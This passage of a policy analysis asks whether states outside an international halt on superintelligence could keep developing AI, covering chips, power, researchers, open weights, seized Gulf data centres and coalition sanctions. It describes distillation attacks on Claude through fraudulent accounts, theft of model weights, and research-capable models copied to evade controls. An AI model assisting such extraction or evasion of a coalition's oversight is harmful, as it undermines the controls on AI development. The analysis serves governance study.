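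The chips may not be in Israel. In August the government planned to build its next supercomputer in another country because it could do so much faster there. Critics objected that this would make a critical resource depend on a foreign government. That objection is decisive for a possible holdout, because a host country that joined the coalition could switch the computer off.

Electricity is one reason for Israel to look abroad for computing. In the summer of 2026, its electricity regulator stopped approving new grid connections for data centres for four months while it reviewed its rules. The pause froze dozens of projects, and the American cloud company CoreWeave decided against entering the market. The directorate expects Israel to be able to supply 2 gigawatts. If the chips need as much power as those at Japan's planned site, 100,000 of them would use about 500 megawatts, a quarter of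 that supply. Israel could therefore power such a cluster, but would have to prioritise it and find a site. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI* lists a land shortage, energy and slow government investment among the reasons the country fell behind.

### Researchers the state does not employ

In 2025 Israel's national AI programme ranked the country at the top of the world for the quality and density of its AI talent, but also found a significant shortage of specialists. Density is a misleading guide to what a holdout could do, because a country of about ten million people can have many specialists per head and still have few who have trained a large model.

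The government also considers emigration a serious problem. The directorate wants to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, but only three had agreed by August 2026. An earlier plan would have spent NIS 2 billion on attracting and training researchers. These efforts do not show how many AI researchers have left since the war began in October 2023.

Competition has pushed pay for the best AI researchers who stay in Israel to as much as NIS 90,000 a month, plus stock options, according to Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026). The state's budget for "moonshots", its most ambitious AI research projects, is about NIS 90 million over several years. That would pay about 80 researchers at the top rate for one year, with nothing left for computing.

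AI21 Labs was the most obvious Israeli candidate for a place among developers of large language models. Two AI professors, Amnon Shashua and Yoav Shoham, founded it in 2017 with the entrepreneur Ori Goshen, and it raised about $336 million. In May 2026 it laid off 110 of its 180 employees and stopped developing its Jamba models. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* attributes the failure to the cost of computing, a small home market and too many products at once. Industry estimates put AI21's yearly revenue below $50 million for several years.

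Many of AI21's remaining engineers were expected to join Nebius in Tel Aviv in a deal worth tens of millions of dollars, though AI21 denied that it had been sold. If they did, Nebius, the Dutch company that owns the national supercomputer, would also employ some of the few people in Israel who have built large models. This might make a joint project easier to organise, but the state would have to negotiate with a foreign company for both the engineers and the computer.

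The American company Anthropic negotiated to buy Decart, a start-up with about 100 employees at its Israeli development centre, for $6 billion, but the deal collapsed in September 2026. People close to Decart told Globes (*Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition*) that its founders had refused to move the company's centre of operations to San Francisco. Anthropic may instead have lost interest after examining the technology. If the people close to Decart are right, some leading researchers are willing to give up a great deal of money to stay in Israel. Decart's first technology let each chip do more work when running language models, which is useful in a country with few chips.

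The team most relevant to a halt belongs to Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded to build safe superintelligence. The company has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv and has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That is several times the Israeli directorate's budget. In July 2026 it gained access to Nvidia's newest system, as SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported. If the United States banned work on superintelligence and Israel did not, the Tel Aviv office could legally continue. But its researchers would need computing outside American control, and Israel has little of it.

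Other foreign companies are less committed to Israel. The American firms ZoomInfo and Shutterfly have closed their Israeli development centres, according to Ynetnews' *The AI layoff tsunami*. In July 2026 OpenAI had no plans to open even an office there, according to people close to the company quoted in Globes' *OpenAI to manage Israel operations from abroad* (2026).

The state could direct only a small part of this talent through its own staff, since the directorate employs about 20 people. Its best way to direct more is through the army, which has compulsory service and is starting a graduate programme for AI experts. In an emergency, the army could also call up reservists who work for private companies. They might form a capable team for a few months, but a frontier project would take years, and the companies would keep their code and computers.

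### Four national plans in seven years

Israel's governments have repeatedly announced more ambitious AI plans than they were willing to fund. The first plan, ready in 2019, recommended NIS 10 billion, but the government abandoned it during a series of elections. The second recommended NIS 5 billion but received about NIS 1 billion. In 2025 a committee under Jacob Nagel, a retired brigadier general, proposed NIS 25 billion over five years, including NIS 18 billion for a supercomputer with 60,000 Nvidia chips.

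The current plan has no itemised budget. Its head, Erez Askal, used to command a military intelligence unit. Calcalist reports that the state classed his job as a security position, which helped it appoint him without an open competition. The defence ministry's research directorate also takes part in the national AI programme. The security establishment therefore has influence over AI policy, but it may make its own purchases from foreign companies. Globes' *AI giants establish Israeli presence* (2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX competing for Israeli defence budgets.

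In August the directorate had invited proposals for an Israeli language model but had not decided whether to go ahead or who should build it. The state had spent millions of shekels on an earlier Hebrew model before that attempt ended, after ChatGPT appeared. In November Askal included a national model in his plans, along with the 100,000 chips, according to Arutz Sheva's *ישראל נערכת לעידן חדש* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* reported his argument that foreign companies could gain control over essential services within five to seven years. A model can help run hospitals and water systems during a crisis without being near the frontier.

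Askal said in June that the great powers were in a "crazy-paced arms race" over research, energy and models, and that Israel's advantage lay in applying AI to practical problems. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise argues that profits are moving from training models to using them. *Israel built the Iron Dome*, an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, goes further and urges the government to fund a frontier model in its 2027 budget so that Israel never has to ask permission to defend itself against cyberattacks.

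### What would stop Israel first

Money is the first obstacle today. Nvidia is willing to sell, and Israel has engineers who could use the chips, but the finance ministry will not pay for 100,000 of them. A government that believed its survival was at stake could probably find $13.5 billion. It would then face the shortage of grid connections. It could ease that shortage by putting the computers abroad, but it would lose control over them.

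Once a halt began, Israel's dependence on the United States would become the tighter limit. Israel defied outside pressure when it built its undeclared nuclear weapons, but it could not make Nvidia's chips or buy comparable ones from another ally. It would have almost nothing beyond the chips already installed in the country. At present those are enough to exceed the training cap within days, and perhaps to train a model like Motif 3, but far too few for the experiments needed to go beyond the frontier.

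## Using other countries' models, data centres and researchers

A country's own chips and engineers may be a poor guide to what it could do as a holdout, because it could also use those of other countries. It could start from published model weights, copy models that companies keep private, take over foreign-owned data centres on its territory, or hire researchers who had lost their jobs because of the halt.

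### What a published model saves

A developer who downloads open weights can skip most or all of pre-training. Cursor, an American company that makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first continued Kimi's pre-training on data that emphasised code, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

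Kimi's original training accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, according to a Cursor vice president quoted in Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. Open weights therefore saved Cursor between 15% and 25% of the compute, while T-Bank says using Qwen saved it up to 90% of the cost. Both figures can be right, because a base model saves a fixed amount and Cursor did far more training afterwards than T-Bank did.

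That training had a large effect. Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and first on a set of hard programming tasks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor built the model only for programming, so the rankings are weak evidence of its other abilities, but AI research is largely programming.

A rough estimate shows what a holdout would need to do the same. If Kimi K2.5 took as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then for Composer 2.5 Cursor added:

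3.8 × 10²⁴ × 0.85 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

All five countries have enough chips for a post-training run of about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, it would take about seven weeks on Russia's 13,000 H100-equivalents and about five months on Sarvam's 4,096 H100s in India. Such a run would far exceed MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further post-training. But 1,000 H100s can pass that limit in three days, so inspectors could easily miss a smaller violation.

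A developer that starts from another company's weights still depends on that company for the next base model, and licences are getting stricter. Kan and colleagues report that any company earning more than $20 million a year from running models for customers must negotiate separate terms with Moonshot to offer its newer Kimi K3. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership. A company that a court can punish has reason to follow these licences, but a government willing to defy both Washington and Beijing would probably ignore them.

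The end of new releases would matter more. Chinese laboratories already seem to be keeping their best models private, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Kan and colleagues imagine a company in 2028 that must run AI on its own computers and is stuck with a model from 2027, because nobody has published a better one. If China joined a halt, everyone who builds on Chinese weights would be in that position, including the American developers described in Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026). But an old model is a handicap only while competitors have newer ones. After a halt, every holdout would start from the best open-weight model already published, and that model would not go out of date.

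### Copying models that companies keep private

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, competitors can copy some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

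Commercial developers work on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MeriTalk reported that three American security agencies made similar accusations against six companies in September 2026. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

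How much distillation helped is disputed. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Both sides have a stake in the answer, as does Anthropic, which sells the models in question and wants stricter controls on chips. A clean test would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

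Distillation can transfer selected skills to a smaller model, but AsiaOne reports that it cannot reproduce everything the stronger model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. It also leaves developers dependent on whoever builds the stronger model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

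Distillation could continue during a halt because people could still use existing models. To stop it, companies would have to refuse customers in holdout states and catch those who used false identities, which Anthropic has found difficult. Kan and colleagues think OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually stop giving outside developers direct access to their most capable models anyway. Even then, a holdout could reuse any answers it had already collected.

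Stolen weights would be much more valuable, because the thief would have the whole model, including abilities its developer had never released. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at eight bits per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. The thief could run it on far fewer chips than were needed to train it, and could also train it further, as Cursor did with Kimi.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) names the theft of weights as a risk but gives no example. In the nearest documented case, the US Justice Department accused a former Google engineer in a 2024 indictment of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Trade secrets can help a rival build a model but, unlike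 weights, don't give it a finished one.

The danger of theft would grow with the length of a halt. Normally, a stolen model loses its value within a year or two as better ones appear. During a halt, the strongest weights would remain the strongest, so their owners would have to guard them until it ended. Even a 2% chance of theft each year would add up to about a one-in-three chance over the 20 years that ControlAI proposes.

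### Data centres in the Gulf

A holdout also needs somewhere to train and run these models, and many countries already host large numbers of foreign-owned chips. Yi, Nie and colleagues examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The largest plans are in the Gulf. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* explains that cheap energy and light regulation attract American companies to the region.

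In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The Emirati company G42 leads the project. The UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president, controls G42. The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the site will start with 200 megawatts and 253,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and reach one gigawatt and about two million H100-equivalents around January 2028. Two million H100-equivalents is about as much as China's entire stock today. The December date is uncertain because Epoch AI's latest satellite image is from November 2025, when the first two buildings were only partly complete.

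At 40% utilisation, the first stage could exceed MIRI's cap in under three hours and repeat Grok 4's training in about eight weeks. The full gigawatt would need a week to repeat Grok 4's training and about ten weeks to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the extrapolated size of the largest runs of late 2026. None of the five countries has anything comparable in operation.

Saudi Arabia is further behind. Its deal with Washington covered about 1 gigawatt and a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. Humain, a company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion per gigawatt for Stargate UAE, the $2.5 billion would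 pay for about 66 megawatts.

Smaller clusters already exist. According to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026), the Abu Dhabi company Aleria deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips in August 2026, though its expansion includes a data centre in the United States.

### What happens after a seizure

A host government could use its soldiers and laws to seize the chips in a data centre, but in Abu Dhabi it may not have to. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips in Stargate UAE, so the government might only have to evict OpenAI. Just Security says that under the wider deal, G42 would get a fifth of the chips that the UAE may import each year and American companies would get the rest. It warns that the US government may fear a single national project taking over every chip on the campus.

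OpenAI would notice an open seizure almost immediately, because its own work would stop. The state could try to hide a smaller diversion by using spare chips and leaving most services running, but a large training run would take up most of the first stage for weeks. Once the foreign operators found out, they would withdraw their engineers and block whatever they could control from abroad. The state would then have to run the network, the cooling and the software that divides work among the chips, and it would need people who had run such a system before. Even with willing suppliers, Sarvam's much smaller clusters took time to become reliable.

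NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* notes that "hosting hardware is not the same as governing it." Even if a government breaks a contract by force, it cannot make a foreign supplier keep sending parts and updates.

Spare parts would run out slowly, however. MIRI expects the number of chips outside a coalition to shrink as chips wear out. If a tenth failed each year, a seized site would still have more than 80% of its chips after two years. A missing network switch or cooling pump could disrupt the site sooner, but a holdout could take parts from idle racks. The lack of supplies would therefore be a bigger obstacle to a research programme lasting many years than to a single ten-week run.

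A seized site could also contain the weights of the models its tenants were running, which Brookings lists among the valuable assets in such data centres. If the owners failed to erase the weights in time, the state would gain both a strong model and the computing power to improve it.

The war with Iran has made data centres in the Gulf less dependable. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE now expects to spread the campus over several sites and is considering air defences and underground buildings. Splitting up the chips would make it harder to use them all for one training run, but these protections would make it harder for a coalition to stop a run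 by attacking the buildings.

The UAE has strong reasons not to try. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, and Stargate UAE stands near an air base that hosts American troops. Saudi Arabia also depends on American export licences. The greater worry is that the Gulf states show how quickly a country can acquire a lot of computing power without inventing or manufacturing any of the hardware. India could reach a similar position when Google builds its site in Visakhapatnam.

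Renting computing power abroad doesn't require military force. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. A coalition could stop such rentals more easily than a seizure if the chips' owner or the host country were a member.

### Researchers without a laboratory

Chips and weights are of limited use to a state without researchers who can improve a model. Second-tier AI states have had little success in recruiting them. Only one team in South Korea's contest used its grant to hire from abroad, and Israel had persuaded just three scientists to return by August 2026. These attempts are a weak guide to what would happen under a halt, because the best researchers can now work for American companies that offer more chips and higher pay. A halt would end those jobs, and a holdout might be the only place where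 the researchers could legally continue their work.

If 10,000 people in the world can contribute to frontier research, which is within MIRI's estimated range, 1% of them would be 100 people, more than three times the staff of South Korea's Motif. Even at $5 million a year each, hiring them would cost a government $500 million a year, a ninth of what it would cost to buy enough H100s to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days.

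Researchers who emigrated from countries with leading AI companies would bring those companies' unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a large training run that goes wrong. This knowledge normally goes out of date quickly because the companies keep changing their methods. Under a halt those methods would stop changing, so the knowledge would remain useful for years.

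A whole laboratory that moved to a holdout could bring its code and a team used to working together. The move would be easiest for a laboratory that already had an office there, as Safe Superintelligence does in Tel Aviv. Nebius, which Yandex's founder built outside Russia, is a partial precedent.

However, most frontier researchers are used to far more chips than a second-tier state can offer. Russia, at war and short of chips, would probably struggle most to recruit them. Japan or South Korea would be more attractive, and the UAE could offer both money and computing power. Many researchers would probably refuse on principle, judging by how many signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement.

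MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, so a holdout would have to outbid the coalition to hire them. Paying 10,000 people $1 million a year would cost $10 billion, about a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates it would cost to build Stargate UAE. MIRI would also make them liable to arrest for banned research in any country, so an emigrant might never be able to return home safely. Together these measures would probably keep most people from leaving, but they would work less well on those who thought the halt was a mistake and had family or citizenship in a holdout state.

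### Whether a follower could take the lead

These shortcuts all depend on what others have already built, so a sceptic can argue that they let a holdout catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has made a related argument about China. According to Axios, he expects American companies to get better at blocking distillation and thinks the abilities of models that rely on it may not hold up.

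Cursor came first on a hard benchmark with Composer 2.5, which it trained from another company's base model. This is evidence that developers who start with a borrowed model can improve on it. Distillation trains a model to imitate a teacher model's answers, whereas reinforcement learning can reward any program that passes a test, even if no teacher would have written it. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result, as in programming and much of mathematics. It is harder to reward a model for choosing a promising research question, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

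MIRI expects that if the leading country stopped alone, the one in second place would "simply catch up and then continue development as before". The claim about catching up is convincing, because a country that stays a year behind the leaders is advancing as fast as they are. If they stopped and it kept its pace, it would draw level in about a year. But part of that pace comes from outside help, and a coalition that included the second-placed country could cut off most of that help to countries further back.

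How fast a holdout could advance alone depends on how research progress grows with compute. If progress grows with the square root of compute, a holdout with a quarter as many chips makes half as much progress. The table shows estimates of how long different groups of chips would take to produce one year of the world's recent progress, assuming the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, ten times China's stock, and developers use a fifth of them for research.

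| Chips used for research | If progress is proportional to compute | If progress grows with the square root of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's, by the middle estimate | 300 years | 18 years |
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 16 years | 4 years |
| Stargate UAE at full size, or all of China's today | 2 years | 17 months |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and they ignore differences in skill. Anthropic argues that developers find better algorithms by running many experiments. This supports the middle column, though Anthropic also uses the argument to defend controls on chip sales. Either way, Russia would take a very long time to get far beyond the best models that existed when the halt began, while a state with a full gigawatt of working chips could do it before the halt ended.

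The table is also based on the assumption that people do the research. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that frontier models increasingly carry out AI research and will help build their successors. A holdout that copied a model able to do most of this work alone could run many instances of it and would hardly need to recruit anyone.

Copies of a model that could do research would still need chips to run on and to use for experiments. Automated research would therefore help a Gulf state, with many chips and few researchers, much more than Russia, which has few chips. The most dangerous combination would be a stolen model that could do research and a large data centre that its owners no longer controlled. If the halt began while models still needed people to direct them, whoever stole the model would also need to find those people.

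## What a coalition could do to a state that refuses

A coalition would want to stop a holdout before it had a strong model, a large data centre and the people to use them. MIRI's draft treaty gives members several ways to do this, from offering benefits to destroying hardware. Under its first article, members must support, or at least not obstruct, one another's reasonable efforts to prevent superintelligence in countries outside the agreement.

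### From shared computing to military force

The mildest measure is to offer countries benefits for joining. Members could keep using their AI chips under inspection, while countries outside would lose access to new ones. MIRI would also open the coalition's computing clusters to members for socially useful work, and have richer members share costs with poorer ones. This works only if inspectors can tell whether a chip is running an old model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop controls inside the chips that a capable state could not defeat. Until then, members would have to accept inspectors on site or keep the chips switched off.

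Many governments want their own AI mainly so that no foreigner can switch it off. The offer of supervised computing conflicts with that aim, because the draft allows for controls that would let the coalition's Executive Council switch chips off remotely. The offer might still satisfy India, which mostly wants AI for farms, clinics and public services, but it would appeal much less to Russia.

The coalition could next refuse to sell a holdout AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members would also need permission to sell it any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. That includes the processors in phones and laptops, so refusing permission could hurt the holdout's whole economy. The holdout could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but Scher and colleagues would let the coalition end that too, along with access to AI models. All this requires the cooperation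 of every important supplier and much better policing of smuggling than the United States has managed with China.

A third set of rules would bar members and their citizens from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research, or supplying tools for it. Scher and colleagues wrote these rules to cover cases such as a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. If the Netherlands joined and Israel used its national supercomputer for banned research, the Dutch company Nebius would have to stop running the machine. The rules depend on governments discovering such work and prosecuting their own citizens for what they did abroad.

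If these measures fail, members can restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from holdouts, so that their companies could not profit by undercutting firms that follow the rules. Sanctions work only if the holdout's main trading partners take part, and an appeal to the Security Council would be useless against Russia, which can veto its resolutions.

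The draft calls its last resort Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, a member could sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The member would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to annex territory or change a government.

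An attacker must first find the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000. Force could therefore stop an attempt to match the frontier, but would be unreliable against a cluster just large enough to break the training cap.

The legal basis is also weak. Members promise not to treat a justified attack as an act of aggression, but a holdout has made no such promise. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not obviously an armed attack. The Executive Council would review each attack, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Smaller states might reasonably fear that the two powers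 would abuse this.

### The suppliers a coalition would need

A coalition could plausibly deny AI chips to a state that refuses, because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants run the process behind most AI chips. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that those plants need to print a chip's smallest features. MIRI concludes that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

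Taiwan would have to take part even though China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could accept inspections of its chip factories in a similar way.

South Korea's part of the chain is high-bandwidth memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung 33%. The American firm Micron had nearly all the rest.

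Japan's importance is less visible because its companies mostly supply other chipmakers. They make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in advanced lithography, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that spread these chemicals on wafers for ASML's most advanced equipment. Japan has already used this position once, in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean factories kept running on stocks, licensed imports and new suppliers until Japan lifted the controls in 2023. This is weak evidence about the effects of a full embargo, because Japan kept approving some sales.

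If Russia refused to join a halt, the coalition would lose no important supplier. If South Korea refused, most of the world's high-bandwidth memory would come from factories without inspectors. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring this memory first when monitoring chip production. South Korea could combine the memory with processors from Samsung's own factories or sell it to other holdouts. Japan could sell materials and machines to a country trying to build a chip industry, though the results would take years to appear.

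The coalition could cope with fewer new chips. Scher and colleagues would in any case allow limits on production, so that members could replace old chips and expand modestly but not stockpile. The gap in monitoring would be more serious, and it gives Seoul and Tokyo a strong bargaining position. Under the draft, states with "specific leverage over AI development" could be added to the Executive Council, though each new seat would bring another veto.

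### Pax Silica

The United States already leads a group that includes most of these suppliers. Seven countries, among them Japan, South Korea and Israel, founded Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and factories that AI needs. Its declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). India joined in February (Fortune, 2026), and the Netherlands followed in June despite tension with Washington over restrictions in the American MATCH Act (Martindale, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, 2026).

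Of the five possible holdouts, only Russia is outside the Pax Silica consortium. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) also lists Kazakhstan, through which Russian buyers have obtained Nvidia chips, as a member.

Members have promised each other very little, though. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the founding document a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new chip policies. In November 2026 the United States, India and eight other countries signed a further declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). It provides for five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute also notes that Japan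 and the Netherlands had earlier aligned their export controls with American ones, which is better evidence of what allies will do.

Pax Silica also has nearly the opposite purpose to a halt, since it aims to help members build more AI in competition with China. In June 2026, 35 countries committed in a separate declaration to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The diplomatic contacts could still be useful for a halt, but governments would have to agree on a new goal, probably with China taking part.

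### How long a holdout's chips would last

A holdout cut off from new chips would still have the ones it already owns, although Scher and colleagues say AI chips usually last only a few years.

How soon companies replace their chips is a poor guide to how long a holdout could use its own. Companies usually replace working chips because newer ones do more computing for the same electricity, but a government that cannot buy new ones can keep the old ones running. A halt would also slow obsolescence, because an H100 would stop falling further behind once the coalition's own chips stopped improving.

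A holdout's chips would continue to break down. In 2024 Meta reported that faulty processors and memory had interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100s about 220 times in 54 days. If every interruption had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 9% a year. Many chips probably recovered, so the true rate may be lower, but a holdout would struggle to get repairs. The table applies different loss rates to the middle estimate of Russia's stock, 13,000 H100-equivalents, assuming Russia used them all for one run at 40% utilisation.

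| Chips that fail each year | Time until half have failed | Share left after 10 years | Time for Russia to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 60% | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 35% | 3.7 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 11% | 5.1 years |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 3% | Never |

Better algorithms could make up for these losses. At a failure rate of 10%, Russian researchers would offset them by cutting the computing needed for a given result by 10% a year. Algorithms worldwide have recently improved much faster than that, so ageing hardware would contain a holdout only if its research had almost stopped too.

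The coalition could do more about chips it had not yet sold. Scher and colleagues describe hardware locks that need regular approval from several countries. If a state left the agreement, its chips would stop working once the other countries stopped approving them. Locks in new chips would not affect the H100s already in Russian and Indian data centres.

### Pressure on each of the five

The coalition's leverage depends on what each country needs from its members. The table assumes that both the United States and China have joined.

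| Country | Relationship with the United States | Strongest pressure on it | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Adversary, under sanctions | Loss of trade with China | Yes, thousands |
| India | Partner without a defence treaty | Loss of imported chips and export markets | Yes |
| South Korea | Treaty ally that hosts American troops | Loss of American protection and factory equipment | No |
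| Japan | Treaty ally that hosts American troops | Loss of American protection and Nvidia chips | No |
| Israel | Close partner that receives military aid | Loss of American weapons and chips | Yes, undeclared |

Western countries have already used most of their economic leverage over Russia, so further sanctions from them would change little. China, Russia's largest trading partner, could still do great damage by cutting off electronics and buying less oil. A coalition's ability to coerce Russia therefore depends mainly on China.

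India has shown that it can resist American pressure. Fortune reports that India joined Pax Silica after its "unabated purchase" of discounted Russian oil briefly strained relations with the United States, so it repaired the relationship without giving up the oil. But AI chips would be harder to replace than oil, which India can buy from many exporters.

South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence, and China and the United States are their two largest trading partners, so they would find it very hard to defy both. But severe sanctions would damage the coalition's supply of chips, and American leaders would be very reluctant to abandon allies that face a nuclear-armed North Korea. Bargaining seems much more likely than punishment. The coalition might offer a higher cap for industrial models or a seat on the Executive Council.

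Israel is probably the least able to hold out if Washington is determined, because it needs American weapons and chips. However, American governments have often hesitated to use military aid as leverage against Israel, for domestic political and strategic reasons.

### Whether nuclear weapons amount to a veto

A common objection to any halt is that every nuclear-armed country has a veto. The coalition could not safely invade such a country or bomb its data centres, so it could not stop a government willing to accept every lesser penalty. The objection would apply to Russia, India and Israel, although India and Israel have far fewer weapons than Russia and could not threaten the whole coalition as much.

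Most of the measures in the draft do not involve an invasion. If a coalition refused to sell chips to a state, that state would have no attacking force to fire on, and a threat to start a nuclear war over the refusal would be hard to believe. Russia has been under severe technology sanctions since 2022, and North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006. Neither has used a nuclear weapon in response. Sabotage is riskier, but the attacker can hide its role and the damage can look like an accident. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly developed it together.

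A nuclear arsenal does not prevent every physical attack either. Ukraine has repeatedly struck targets inside Russia, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, whereas an American or Chinese strike on a Russian data centre might look like the start of a much larger attack, especially if Russia's leaders thought the computers inside were essential to their survival. The precedents MIRI cites for open force, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025, were both attacks on countries without nuclear weapons.

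Nuclear weapons probably protect a holdout against open force but not against the loss of chips, trade and foreign experts. This protection matters most for a country that already has enough hardware. Russia has so little that denying it more could keep it far from the frontier without any attack. If a nuclear-armed state had a gigawatt of AI chips before the halt began, denial would work too slowly, and the coalition would be left with sabotage and threats it might not dare to carry out.

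Russia could also threaten to attack any country that seemed close to superintelligence, so its weapons give it some power to stop others as well as to resist them. That could be a reason to join a halt if its leaders thought other countries were much more likely to build superintelligence first.

A coalition's offer to Russia might have to include a formal veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty from If Anyone Builds It, reserved seats on its 15-member council for Russia and the other permanent members of the UN Security Council. The treaty's council took most decisions by majority vote, so Russia could have been outvoted. In the later version every council member has a veto, so if Russia joined the council, it could block inspections and changes to the training cap.

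### What nuclear history suggests

South Korea's nuclear programme is the most encouraging precedent for a coalition. President Park Chung-hee began secret work on a bomb in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing about 20,000 troops from the country. His government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States pressed France to drop the sale, threatened to withhold financing for a South Korean power reactor and warned South Korea that the whole security relationship was at risk. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in 1976, although some weapons research continued for a few more years.

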